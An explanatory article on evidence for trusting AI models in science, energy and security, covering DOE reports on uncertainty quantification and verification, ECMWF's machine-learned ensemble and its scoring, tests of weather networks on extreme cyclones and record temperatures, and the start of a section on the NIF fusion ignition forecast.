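# Uncertainty quantification, interpretability and verification of AI in science, energy and security

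## Why the three requirements are asked for together

Uncertainty quantification, interpretability and verification are three kinds of evidence that scientists, engineers and regulators seek before they rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) model in work where mistakes have serious consequences. Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely a model's output is to be wrong by a given amount. Interpretability is how well people can understand the way the model reaches its outputs. Verification checks that the model does what its builders specified, and is usually paired with validation, which compares the model with the real system. Institutions that forecast the weather, run fusion experiments, license reactors and operate power grids ask for this evidence. The US Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has explained at length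 why it wants all three together.

### A decision in a control room

On a cold afternoon, a regional grid operator's machine-learned model might forecast that the flow on one transmission line will peak that evening at 94 percent of the line's limit. The operator could leave the schedule alone or pay $50,000 for a power station beyond the line to generate more, which would reduce the line's flow. An overload would cost about $1 million. These figures are illustrative, but the setting is plausible. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists, among tools in use or in preparation, machine learning that helps grid operators work faster through contingency assessments, which check what would happen if a line or a generator failed.

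A forecast of 94 percent looks safe on its own. Suppose the model also gives a range of 85 to 103 percent, with a nine-in-ten chance that the true peak falls inside it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of an overload is about 14 percent. The expected loss from doing nothing is then 0.14 × $1 million, or $140,000, so paying $50,000 to act is the better choice. In general, the operator should act whenever the chance of an overload exceeds the cost of acting divided by the cost of the overload, which is 5 percent here. The operator needs a statement of uncertainty to apply this rule, because the forecast alone doesn't give the chance of an overload.

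The operator then gets an explanation of the forecast, which shows that the 94 percent depends mainly on the output of one wind farm, whose meter has sent the same reading for six hours. The operator phones the farm and learns that the meter has frozen. The operator could not have learned this from the range, because the model computed it from the same frozen reading, or from the model's record in earlier winters, because the meter worked then.

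The model produces both the range and the explanation, and they would look just as convincing if the model were wrong. Engineers who compared two winters of forecasts with metered flows can tell the operator how often the ranges held, and that the coldest evening in the comparison was −12 °C, while tonight will reach −20 °C. Colleagues who checked the program can rule out that somebody entered the line's summer limit by mistake.

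### The terms, with an example of calibration

Specialists divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system, such as gusts of wind, and remains however much data engineers collect. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge or data, such as the missing evenings at −20 °C, and shrinks as engineers learn more. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023) proposes different data for each. For example, hardware tests would reduce the epistemic uncertainty of a digital twin, a computer model that tracks one particular machine, and records from field operation would describe the twin's aleatoric uncertainty.

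A stated probability is only worth acting on if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent probability happen about 70 percent of the time. Suppose the grid model gave a 3 percent chance of overload on each of 400 past evenings. If it is well calibrated, about 12 of those evenings ended in an overload. If the logs show 36, the real frequency was 9 percent. The operator is right to keep the $50,000 when the expected loss is $30,000, as it is at 3 percent, but at 9 percent the expected loss is $90,000 and the operator should have paid.

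Chance alone would almost never produce 36 overloads when 12 were expected. Ten such evenings, though, would be too few to tell a true overload rate of 3 percent from one of 9 percent. All ten would pass without an overload about 74 percent of the time at the lower rate and about 39 percent of the time at the higher one.

For ranges, calibration is measured by coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the model's intervals. Out of a hundred 90 percent intervals, about ninety should contain the true value. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave the long-run average every evening would be calibrated but would not help distinguish a dangerous evening from a quiet one.

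An explanation is narrower than interpretability. It accounts for one output, often with a list or map of the inputs that mattered, and it can be wrong about the model. A faulty explanation method might have led the operator to check a healthy meter while the real problem was elsewhere.

A model is always validated for an intended use, which is defined by the decision it serves, the conditions it covers and the weight its output carries. Success at planning next month's maintenance does not validate a model for an emergency on a cold evening. The cold evening is a case of distribution shift, which means that the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to develop it. Distribution shift is a particular worry with surrogate models, fast learned models that stand in for slow physics simulations, because they are usually trained only on the conditions that somebody chose to simulate.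 Engineers often treat verification, validation and uncertainty quantification as a single body of practice, abbreviated as VVUQ. Interpretability was added later and came from machine learning.

### Four meanings of "verification"

| Who uses the word | What they check | Name used from here on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation engineers | Whether a program solves its equations correctly and with little numerical error | Verification |
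| Software engineers | Whether a program meets its written specification, by testing, review or proof | Verification |
| Weather forecasters | How past forecasts compare with the weather that followed | Validation (or "forecast verification") |
| Treaty inspectors | Whether a state is keeping its commitments | Treaty verification |

"Verification" can have different meanings within one document. In chapter 12 of the Department of Energy's 2023 report, checking whether an algorithm is correct involves formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a program has a stated property. In chapter 10, on nuclear security, verification means inspectors checking compliance with arms control treaties.

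The term "validation" also needs care. Chapter 12 includes cross-validation, in which machine-learning researchers train a model on part of a data set and test it on the rest. This is a weaker check than a comparison with the real system because the held-back data share the faults of the training data. If a simulation produced both, the test uses no measurements of the real system.

### The argument of 2023

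Scientists from the national laboratories wrote the Department of Energy's 2023 report as a research agenda. They would carry out much of the research themselves, so their account of what AI lacks is also a case for funding. Chapter 12 places the department at the frontier of research on uncertainty, verification and validation, and asks for substantial investment. This doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it does mean that the three chapters offer arguments and examples, and no experiment comparing AI systems with and without the evidence they call for.

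Chapter 8, on energy, states the combined demand most compactly. It calls for AI for energy systems that makes provably robust recommendations, accounts for uncertainty in measurements and forecasts, and gives explanations people can understand. A nearby passage adds verification and validation over the whole life of the data and the model. Between them, the chapters on energy, nuclear security and mathematics give four reasons for asking for these requirements together.

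One reason is the cost of failure. The Department of Energy cites estimates of $10 billion for the 2003 blackout that began in Ohio and spread across the Northeast, and of up to $130 billion in Texas for the 2021 winter outage. AI caused neither event, but the estimates show how much a grid failure can cost. Electricity, gas, transport and communications networks depend on one another, so a disturbance in one can cascade through the others.

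The high-consequence events that matter most are also rare, so data on them are scarce. Energy records may contain no examples, and a model can then misinterpret such events when they occur. The Department of Energy describes a harder version of this problem in the nuclear stockpile. Engineers would like a classifier that recognizes aging components, but many of the systems exist in small numbers and few have ever failed. Simulations could supply artificial examples, but the necessary models of aged materials do not yet exist. Analysts who search for hidden weapons programs also have very few events of interest to learn from, whereas commercial developers often have millions.

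Scarcity also limits testing. The same document cites a standard of 99.999 percent reliability for critical infrastructure, which allows about five minutes of outage a year, and says control software should do at least as well. To be 95 percent confident that a controller fails in fewer than one in 100,000 situations, engineers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. No grid has that many emergencies, so most of the trials would have to be simulated, and someone would then have to validate the simulation.

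The third reason is use beyond the training data. In chapter 12 the Department of Energy contrasts learned models with physical theories. A theory can predict beyond the data that scientists used to build it, because it has to agree with established science. A learned model has fewer constraints and may generalize poorly. Chapter 10 contains a proposal for living with this weakness inside large simulations:

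1. Developers replace the slowest parts of a simulation with surrogates, which can run thousands of times faster.
2. Each time the simulation calls such a part, software estimates how uncertain the surrogate is for the inputs at hand.
3. If the uncertainty is within an acceptable limit, the simulation uses the surrogate.
4. If it is not, the simulation returns to the original physics code, and the difficult case joins the training data for the next version.

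Here uncertainty quantification determines whether the surrogate's prediction is used. The scheme works only if step 2 is reliable, because a wrong prediction with low estimated uncertainty would be accepted.

Finally, people cause some errors deliberately. Energy systems must withstand malicious data as well as bad or missing data. In nonproliferation, the opponent hides the activity and may keep sensors away from it. The Department of Energy also names data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training examples. It asks for ways to audit how developers built and trained a model as well as what the model predicts.

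Much of industry works without these requirements. The Department of Energy holds that uncertainty quantification, verification and validation, and explainability "are not required" for many consumer services, such as face recognition in photo libraries or the interpretation of voice commands. This is plausible for those uses, where an error is a brief annoyance that the user can see. But the same technology may need more scrutiny in other uses. The department's own laboratories use AI to identify and track physical security threats, where a mistaken identification is more serious than a misfiled photo.

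Chapter 12 divides the methods for earning trust into three groups. Some methods learn with uncertainty built in, for instance by training an ensemble of models and measuring how far they disagree. Some measure how sensitive the output is to inputs and assumptions. The rest check the model against something outside it: other data, a proof of correctness, or human knowledge. Interpretable AI belongs to this last group, where the Department of Energy describes it as "an additional layer of validation". An expert examines how the model reached its output and compares that with what the field already knows. On this view, interpretability is another way to find errors, and has little to do with a right to an explanation or with making users comfortable.

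The same chapter warns that a certificate of robustness or correctness without sound mathematics behind it creates false confidence and leaves a system open to failures that nobody anticipated. The Department of Energy calls this worse than having no certificate. In the control room, whether that is true depends on what the operator would do without a probability. A cautious operator might pay the $50,000 every evening. Given an unfounded 3 percent when the real rate is 9, the same operator would skip the precaution, and the expected cost would rise by $40,000 an evening, to $90,000. An operator who would have taken the risk anyway loses nothing by the false figure. The warning therefore applies most strongly where people are cautious by default, as they are in most of the department's high-consequence work.

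### Which reasons support which requirements

Of the four reasons, only the cost of failure supports all three requirements, though loosely. Evidence that might prevent a mistake is worth more when the mistake is expensive. Cost bears directly on uncertainty, because the operator's 5 percent threshold is a ratio of two costs. But cost alone is no reason to prefer an explanation to a longer validation record. Where outcomes arrive every day, engineers can build a record long enough to trust a model that nobody understands.

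The case for asking for the three requirements together is strongest when data are scarce. If important events are rare, there is little evidence for validating a model or testing its calibration, as the ten evenings showed. Engineers must then draw on other knowledge, by checking whether the model relies on quantities that make physical sense and requiring its stated uncertainty to widen where data run out. Interpretability is most valuable here, because it can partly replace tests that nobody can run. It is still a limited substitute, because the experts who read the explanation have seen as few real failures as the model's data contain.

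The use of surrogates beyond their training data is mainly a reason to require uncertainty quantification and validation, and it links the two. Falling back to the physics code helps only if the surrogate's stated uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions, which is hard to guarantee. The Department of Energy acknowledges that Bayesian methods, which update a prior probability as data arrive, need many assumptions and approximations, and that a method designed for one type of network may not work for another. Engineers therefore have to validate the uncertainty estimate as well as the prediction, for example by testing the surrogate on cases they know are outside the training data and checking whether the estimate rises.

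The threat of attack comes closest to justifying verification alone. A calibrated probability describes how often a model errs on cases like past ones, but attackers look for inputs that cause errors. A model that errs on one input in a million will do very well in random testing and fail every time against an attacker who has found that input. A formal proof that covers every input in a stated range holds no matter who chooses the input, but it protects only against attacks that stay within that range and try to violate the property the engineers chose to prove. An explanation may show that a model relies on a signal that is easy to fake, though an attacker can learn the same thing from it.

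Of the three requirements, interpretability has the weakest separate support. None of the reasons requires it in every case, and its value depends on whether experts catch errors by reading explanations, which the three chapters do not measure. Reading explanations would also become a poorer check if the new models outgrow what experts can follow, which is when the Department of Energy most wants a check. In chapter 12, the department expects problems whose scale and complexity exceed human domain knowledge and expert judgment, so that AI must help to evaluate and certify AI. Chapter 8 criticizes present energy models because people keep them small enough to understand intuitively.

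The argument does not establish how much evidence is enough. Rating schemes such as the Predictive Capability Maturity Model address that question, and the answer depends on the intended use.

### What the department has asked for since

The Department of Energy's AI strategy, dated October 2025, devotes the most space to verification and validation. The department is setting up secure environments for testing AI models, with merit-reviewed access for researchers. Its nuclear security arm is investing in the mathematical foundations of verification and validation, and has published a Trust Calibration Maturity Model for judging the reliability of AI in high-consequence work. ("Calibration" here refers to how much trust people place in a system, not the match between probabilities and frequencies.) Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has a testbed for checking energy-sector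 models for vulnerabilities and resistance to attack, which directly addresses the adversarial reason.

Interpretability gets much less attention. The Department of Energy commits to "explainable AI" but doesn't define it or give a test for whether a system qualifies. The strategic objectives don't mention uncertainty, and none of them requires a model's developers to state how far its output may be from the truth. This is a noticeable change from 2023, when the department put uncertainty at the center of decisions about energy.

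The strategy does call for oversight in proportion to risk, and the Department of Energy will define "high-impact" uses by the possible consequences of failure as well as by their importance to the mission. Governance is therefore organized partly around the consequences of failure, while scarce data and use beyond the training data have no comparable role. The department also intends to define an exemption for AI research more precisely. Its boundary matters for the cases in science because a research model can end up informing an operational decision without anyone reclassifying it.

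A few weeks later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission through Executive Order 14363 of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The program, led by the Department of Energy, is to build a national AI platform for science. The order's stated purposes include training scientific foundation models, which are large general models that others adapt to particular tasks, and creating AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research (Federal Register, 2025, advance copy). The program's main goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025).

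Legal commentators Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, list the conditions under which the department must run the platform: classification rules, supply-chain security, federal cybersecurity standards, and strict control of data access with vetting of outside users. These all protect the platform from people who should not use it, but none, in their account, concerns whether its answers are right. The order also calls for an initial demonstration with existing tools, which can show that the platform runs without showing how often it errs. As Sokhansanj and Arnold stress, an executive order cannot create funding or new legal authority, so the calls for proposals matter more to researchers than the order does.

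Six offices of the Department of Energy, including those for science, electricity and nuclear energy, jointly issued the main call on March 17, 2026 (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). The accompanying announcement, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026), invites interdisciplinary teams to apply novel AI models and frameworks to more than 20 national challenges. A presentation by the Department of Energy (2026) includes AI model development and validation among the subjects for the working groups of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which brings the partners together. These groups can develop shared practice, but their existence does not require a project to pass any test.

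By October 8, 2026, the first year's portfolio had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That day's 12 larger awards totaled $159 million. One goes to a team led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems for a digital twin of SPARC, its fusion demonstration device. The public summary describes the twin as a way to simulate and optimize SPARC's operation, but does not mention how the team will check the twin against the machine or report its uncertainty. This one-sentence summary is weak evidence of what the project must do, since technical conditions normally appear in the call for proposals and the terms of each award.

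## Machine-learned weather forecasts and how their uncertainty is tested

Weather forecasters can test a stated probability more thoroughly than most users of AI, because they learn the outcome of each forecast within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies global forecasts to its member states, put a machine-learned system called AIFS ENS into operation on July 1, 2025. It runs alongside ECMWF's older physics-based system, so forecasters can check both against the same weather each day (ECMWF, 2025). The US weather agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), followed with its own AI system in December 2025.

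### Ensembles, and how a network learns to make one

Nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere, and small errors in the starting state grow as a forecast runs. Forecasting centers therefore run the forecast many times from slightly different starting states. Each run is a member, and the set is an ensemble. If 15 of 50 members have frost in a town, the forecast probability of frost there is 30 percent. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS ENS, also makes random changes to the forecast model, because the model is imperfect too.

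AIFS ENS uses a neural network in place of the physical equations. Developers trained the first weather networks to minimize squared error, which works badly for ensembles. Suppose a network cannot predict whether a storm will pass north or south of a city. If it forecasts a sharp storm in the wrong place, there is error both where the storm was forecast and where it arrived. A weaker storm blurred across both places has a lower expected error, so the network learns to produce blurred forecasts. Blurred ensemble members resemble one another, and Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS-CRPS* that ensembles built from such networks tend to have too little spread.

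Their remedy, which ECMWF adopted for AIFS ENS, puts randomness into the training:

1. Two copies of the network, with identical weights, start from the same past state of the atmosphere. The state comes from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2017.
2. Each copy receives different random noise in its middle layers and makes its own forecast for six hours ahead.
3. A score compares the pair of forecasts with what ERA5 gives for that time.
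4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the score, and repeats this several hundred thousand times.
5. In later stages the copies continue from their own predictions, up to 72 hours ahead. The last stage uses ECMWF's operational analyses, which are its best estimates of the state of the atmosphere, for 2016 to 2023.

In daily use, 50 members start from different states and receive different noise, while a 51st starts from the unaltered state but also receives noise. All 51 share one set of weights, so the ensemble represents uncertainty about the starting state and about how the weather develops, but not about the network itself. If the training data lacked a certain kind of storm, every member has the same gap. Training several networks separately covers part of the uncertainty about the network.

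### The continuous ranked probability score

The score in step 3 is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which forecasters also use to compare finished systems. For M members x₁ to x_M and an observation y, it is:

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The first term is the average distance from the members to the observation. The second term lowers the score as the distances between members grow. A lower score is better, and the score has the same unit as the forecast.

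For example, three ensemble members might forecast 18, 20 and 22 °C when the observed temperature is 21 °C. Their errors are 3, 1 and 1 °C, an average of 1.67 °C. The differences between pairs of members are 2, 4 and 2 °C, and the double sum counts each twice, for a total of 16 °C. Dividing by 2 × 9 gives 0.89 °C, so the score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 °C.

The CRPS of 0.78 can also be calculated from Brier scores. For a single event, such as frost, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible temperature threshold. For thresholds between 18 and 20 °C, the ensemble gives a one-third chance that the temperature is below the threshold. It was not, so the squared error is 1/9 over those two degrees. The error is 4/9 over the next degree and 1/9 over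 the last, so the total is 2/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 7/9, or 0.78.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe, without exaggerating or hedging. A proper score is therefore suitable for training a model as well as for judging its forecasts.

With few members, however, the standard CRPS gives too little credit for spread, because its divisor M² counts each member's zero distance from itself. The "fair" CRPS divides by M(M − 1) instead, which averages only over pairs of different members. In the example, the second term becomes 16/12, or 1.33, and the score falls to 0.33 °C. The fair score uses the three temperatures as a sample to estimate what the forecast would score with unlimited members, whereas the standard score evaluates them as the entire forecast.

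Even if the members and the observation come from the same distribution, the standard score of an ensemble with M members is on average higher than that of an unlimited ensemble by a fraction 1/M. This penalty is 2 percent for 50 members and 50 percent for two. If a network were trained with two members, the standard score would give only half the proper credit for spread, and the network would learn to keep its members too close together.

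The fair score also has a weakness. If all members but one match the observation, the score is a perfect zero wherever the last one lies. For example, members at 21, 21 and 50 °C score zero when the observation is 21 °C. Lang and colleagues therefore trained with a mixture of 95 percent fair and 5 percent standard CRPS, which they call "almost fair". This mixture gives the example ensemble a score of 0.16 °C and keeps nearly all of the fair score's credit for spread.

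Because the CRPS is a single number, even a well-designed version can't show a forecaster whether a poor score comes from inaccurate members or from the wrong amount of spread. It also scores each variable at each place separately, so it doesn't measure whether the wind in one place is consistent with the pressure nearby. AIFS ENS version 2, which ECMWF introduced on May 12, 2026, replaced the almost fair CRPS with a loss that covers several spatial scales.

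### Three checks of calibration

Forecasters test an ensemble's spread by checking whether, over many cases, the standard deviation of its members matches the root-mean-square error of the ensemble average. The spread of AIFS ENS is too large for a range of upper-air variables. ECMWF gives the example of temperature at 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up, between days 2 and 8. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson (2025) think this is probably because AIFS ENS takes its altered starting states from IFS ENS. ECMWF had enlarged those alterations to suit the physics-based model, which has larger errors.

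An ensemble with too much spread leads users to take some unnecessary precautions, but this is less dangerous than too little spread. If a forecast's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C and the ensemble's spread is 2.5 °C, its 90 percent intervals contain the truth about 96 percent of the time.

The comparison can miss errors that cancel. Suppose the spread is 1 °C when the error is 3 °C, and 3 °C when the error is 1 °C. Averaged over equal numbers of both cases, spread and error match, although the spread is too small in the first case and too large in the second.

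A rank histogram gives more detail by showing where observations fall within the ensemble. For each case, forecasters sort the members and note which slot the observation falls in. In the example above, 21 °C lies between the second and third members, which is the third of four slots. If the observation behaves like another member, each slot fills equally often and the histogram is flat. A U shape means the observation falls outside the ensemble too often, so the spread is too small. A dome means the spread is too large, and a slope means the forecasts are biased. With 51 members, about 4 percent of observations should fall outside the ensemble.

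A flat histogram can also arise by accident. Too much spread on some days concentrates observations in the middle, opposite biases on other days concentrate them at the two ends, and the combined histogram can look flat. A forecast that always gave the long-run climate would also produce a flat histogram.

A reliability diagram tests whether the forecast probabilities of a chosen event match how often it occurs. Forecasters collect all the occasions on which the ensemble gave frost a chance of about 30 percent, find how often frost followed, and plot that frequency against 30 percent. They repeat this for other probabilities, and the points for a calibrated forecast lie along the diagonal. The result applies only to the chosen event, so good reliability for frost does not show that forecasts of storm-force wind are reliable. Rare events provide too few cases to locate the points precisely.

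### Comparisons with the physics-based ensemble

Lang and Magnusson compared 1- to 15-day forecasts from AIFS ENS and IFS ENS for March 2024 to March 2025. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, later reviewed ECMWF's operational results, including those of a single-forecast version of the network. They reported a typical reduction in medium-range error of 5 to 15 percent.

| Quantity | Learned model compared with the physics-based one | Reported by |
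|---|---|---|
| Most upper-air variables | Better, by up to 25 percent | Lang and Magnusson |
| Temperature at 2 m | Better at all lead times | Lang and Magnusson |
| Precipitation over 24 hours | Better in the first half of the 15 days | Lang and Magnusson |
| Precipitation, medium range | Better by about 10 percent, or half a day to a day of lead time | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Wind at 10 m, against surface stations | Worse | Lang and Magnusson |
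| Temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up | Worse | Lang and Magnusson |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially better | Haiden and Chevallier |
| Intensity of tropical cyclones | Generally worse, because too weak | Haiden and Chevallier |

ECMWF built both models and reports where the learned model does worse as well as where it does better, which makes the comparison more credible than a developer's usual benchmark. The size of the learned model's advantage is less certain, because ECMWF upgraded the physics-based model in November 2024 and improved its medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent. For most of the test year, the comparison used the older, weaker version.

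The reference used as "truth" also affects the comparison. In the first days of a forecast, AIFS ENS can look worse than IFS ENS when both are checked against ECMWF's own analysis, but not when they are checked against weather balloons and surface stations. The analysis is partly a product of the physics-based model and may share some of its errors. For surface wind, Haiden and Chevallier quote the experts who advise ECMWF's member states as finding AIFS ahead, especially over Europe and flatter terrain, which differs from Lang and Magnusson's view. The experts did not separate the ensemble from the single forecast, which may explain the difference.

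AIFS ENS was less accurate than IFS ENS for some individual events and more accurate for others. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of precipitation in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the peak, AIFS ENS by more. One likely reason is its coarser grid, about 30 km compared with 9 km for IFS ENS. For a heatwave in France two weeks later, AIFS ENS forecast temperatures closer to those observed than IFS ENS did. Lang and Magnusson also list faults that barely affect average scores, such as forecasts of traces of rain in deserts where none fell. Version 2 reduces these faults by imposing physical limits on the output.

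NOAA built its ensemble, AIGEFS, differently. According to NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?*, developers further trained GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network, on recent US analyses and saved the weights at several points during this training. These saved versions make up the 31 members. Because GraphCast's original training minimized squared error, the obvious problem to check for is too little spread among the members.

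Published claims about AIGEFS differ. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports early results of 18 to 24 hours of additional skill over GEFS, NOAA's physics-based ensemble. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes the skill as "comparable", using 9 percent of the computing resources. Neither claim can be compared with ECMWF's figures without the variable and the score, because a gain in hours depends on both. NOAA also runs a hybrid that pools AIGEFS with GEFS, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* rates the hybrid above both. This is plausible because a learned model and a physical one are likely to make different errors.

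### A change in the starting data

AIFS ENS still depends on the physics-based system for its starting states, called analyses, and this exposed it to distribution shift. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system with a new treatment of sea ice and a stronger link between ocean and atmosphere. The upgrade changed the analyses, and the existing version of AIFS ENS made worse forecasts from them.

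ECMWF noticed the problem in advance because it had prototype data. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team added five months of those data to the final training stage and released the retrained networks on the same day as the upgrade. This only partly fixed the problem. In the single-forecast version, errors in Arctic temperature at 2 m were up to 30 percent larger than before when measured against the new analyses, and the ensemble showed the same pattern. Measured against observations, the learned ensemble was still generally better there than the physics-based one. Five months cover less than half of the seasonal cycle, and the team expects more data to help.

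### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

"Gray swans" are weather events that are physically possible but absent from the record, so there are no examples of them to train on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, an early weather network that takes relatively little compute to train.

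The researchers trained five networks on each of five training sets and tested all 25 on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The first set contained the full data. For the second, they removed every moment at which the sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including cyclones of roughly Categories 3 to 5, because stronger cyclones have lower central pressure. For the third, a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept every strong cyclone. For the last two, they removed the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

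The networks trained on the full data and on the control set forecast the 20 storms fairly well, although they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. Their forecast storms stopped deepening at around 980 hPa, whereas a Category 5 storm in these data is below 970 hPa. When a forecast started with an already strong storm, they predicted that it would weaken. The smaller amount of training data was not the cause, because the networks trained on the control set did not fail.

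For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the team ran 255 forecasts with these networks, combining five trainings with 51 starting states. All of them kept the storm's central pressure above 980 hPa, and a forecaster who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong. Some of the agreement came from the experiment's design, because the researchers had shrunk the differences between starting states to a tenth of their usual size. But the five separately trained networks also agreed, which suggests that training more networks on the same incomplete data would not have revealed the gap.

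The failure did not show up in average scores either. The networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, storm tracks and the intensity of weaker storms. Cyclones occupy only about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global simulations, so doubling the errors at those points alone would raise the global average error by about 0.5 percent.

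The networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one basin did much better in that basin, and many of the storms they forecast had pressures well below 970 hPa. They could apparently apply what they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A model may therefore be able to forecast a storm that is unprecedented in one region if similar storms have occurred in another. Sun and colleagues expect the failure to occur in other learned models too, because most learn in the same way. However, they tested only one network design, which produced single forecasts, on one type of event.

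### Results on extremes from 2026

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether the weakness appears with real records. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a grid point broke the record since 1979 for that calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records for 2020, though one heatwave can account for many of them. Most of the learned models beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast on ordinary days, but the physics-based forecast was better on the records at nearly all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely limited to values near the old record.

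Selecting only the days on which a record occurred favors a model that predicts records too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still performed better. They examined only networks that give a single forecast, and training on squared error blurs peaks regardless of the data. They infer that ensembles would probably share the problem because the training data are the same.

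*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, tested three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. It did not include AIFS ENS, but two of the three, FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind's FGN, also learned by minimizing the CRPS. The benchmark scored forecasts of a storm's position by the logarithm of the probability density that each ensemble assigned to the actual position, which is another proper score. FGN scored better than IFS ENS for about 90 percent of the 41 storms scored in 2025. The average difference means that FGN's density at the actual position was typically about two and a half times as high.

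However, FGN and the operational version of GenCast, another DeepMind ensemble, underestimated peak winds, and their rank histograms for intensity showed calibration errors. In a separate comparison on storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better CRPS around cyclones than FourCastNet 3 but a larger error in peak wind for most of the first six days. A better score, even one limited to the area of the storm, therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast of peak wind, which is what a coastal town needs.

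Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms that were known to have become hurricanes, so the test cannot reveal false alarms. It also does not contradict the removal experiment, because these networks had strong cyclones in their training data. Machine-learned models are also weaker on rare tracks. Pangu-Weather, a network from China, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse than them on storms that turned suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

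The weak winds may come more from the data than from the method. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the storms in machine-learned forecasts resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on sharper analyses. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose training also included a database of historical cyclones. The paper reports an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models on track, intensity and size for storms from 2023 to 2025. If independent tests confirm this, better records could correct much of the bias for storms like those of the past, but they would not help with a storm stronger than any in the database.

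### Disturbing the model to see whether it obeys physics

Past weather records can't show how a network will handle such a storm, so meteorologists want to know whether it has learned physics or only patterns. They can test this by disturbing the network's simulated atmosphere in a simple way and comparing the response with what theory predicts. Nobody can find out by reading the network's parameters, of which AIFS ENS, for example, has 229 million.

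Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, ran four classical experiments on Pangu-Weather. They started from a steady, time-averaged atmosphere, so that any change would come from the disturbance they added. In one experiment, they applied constant heating to a spot in the tropics. Theory predicts the Matsuno–Gill response, in which winds converge on the heated region and a pair of low-pressure circulations forms to its west, one on each side of the equator. The network produced this pattern, and large-scale waves spread from it toward higher latitudes. Hakim and Masanam judged the behavior physically realistic in all four experiments.

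The experiments did not resemble the training data, so the network cannot have retrieved a similar map from the past. They are therefore evidence of generalization, and they require no record of rare events. They do not show how the network computes the response, or that the response stays correct when the disturbance is extreme. Although Pangu-Weather passed this physical test, it was among the models that fell short on record heat, cold and wind in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

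Physical realism and accuracy also came apart in the cyclone studies. In a real cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the inward pull of the pressure difference balances the forces from rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the center, V the wind around it, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the center, to a similar degree whether or not the model had been trained on strong cyclones. Both versions would have failed a check of the balance, so the check would not have identified the one that missed Category 5 storms.

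Chalumeau and colleagues found the reverse in FGN and GenCast. Strong wind was correlated with low pressure almost as closely as in ECMWF's analyses (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, against −0.88), but the storms were too weak. Checking only that correlation would have missed the error in intensity.

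## The forecast of fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility

In late November 2022, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated the probability of ignition at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the laboratory's giant laser. Ignition had never happened in a laboratory. A few days later the team had a single outcome to compare with its forecast, whereas weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands. Spears and colleagues published the forecast in *Science* in August 2025, and by then its main figure had changed.

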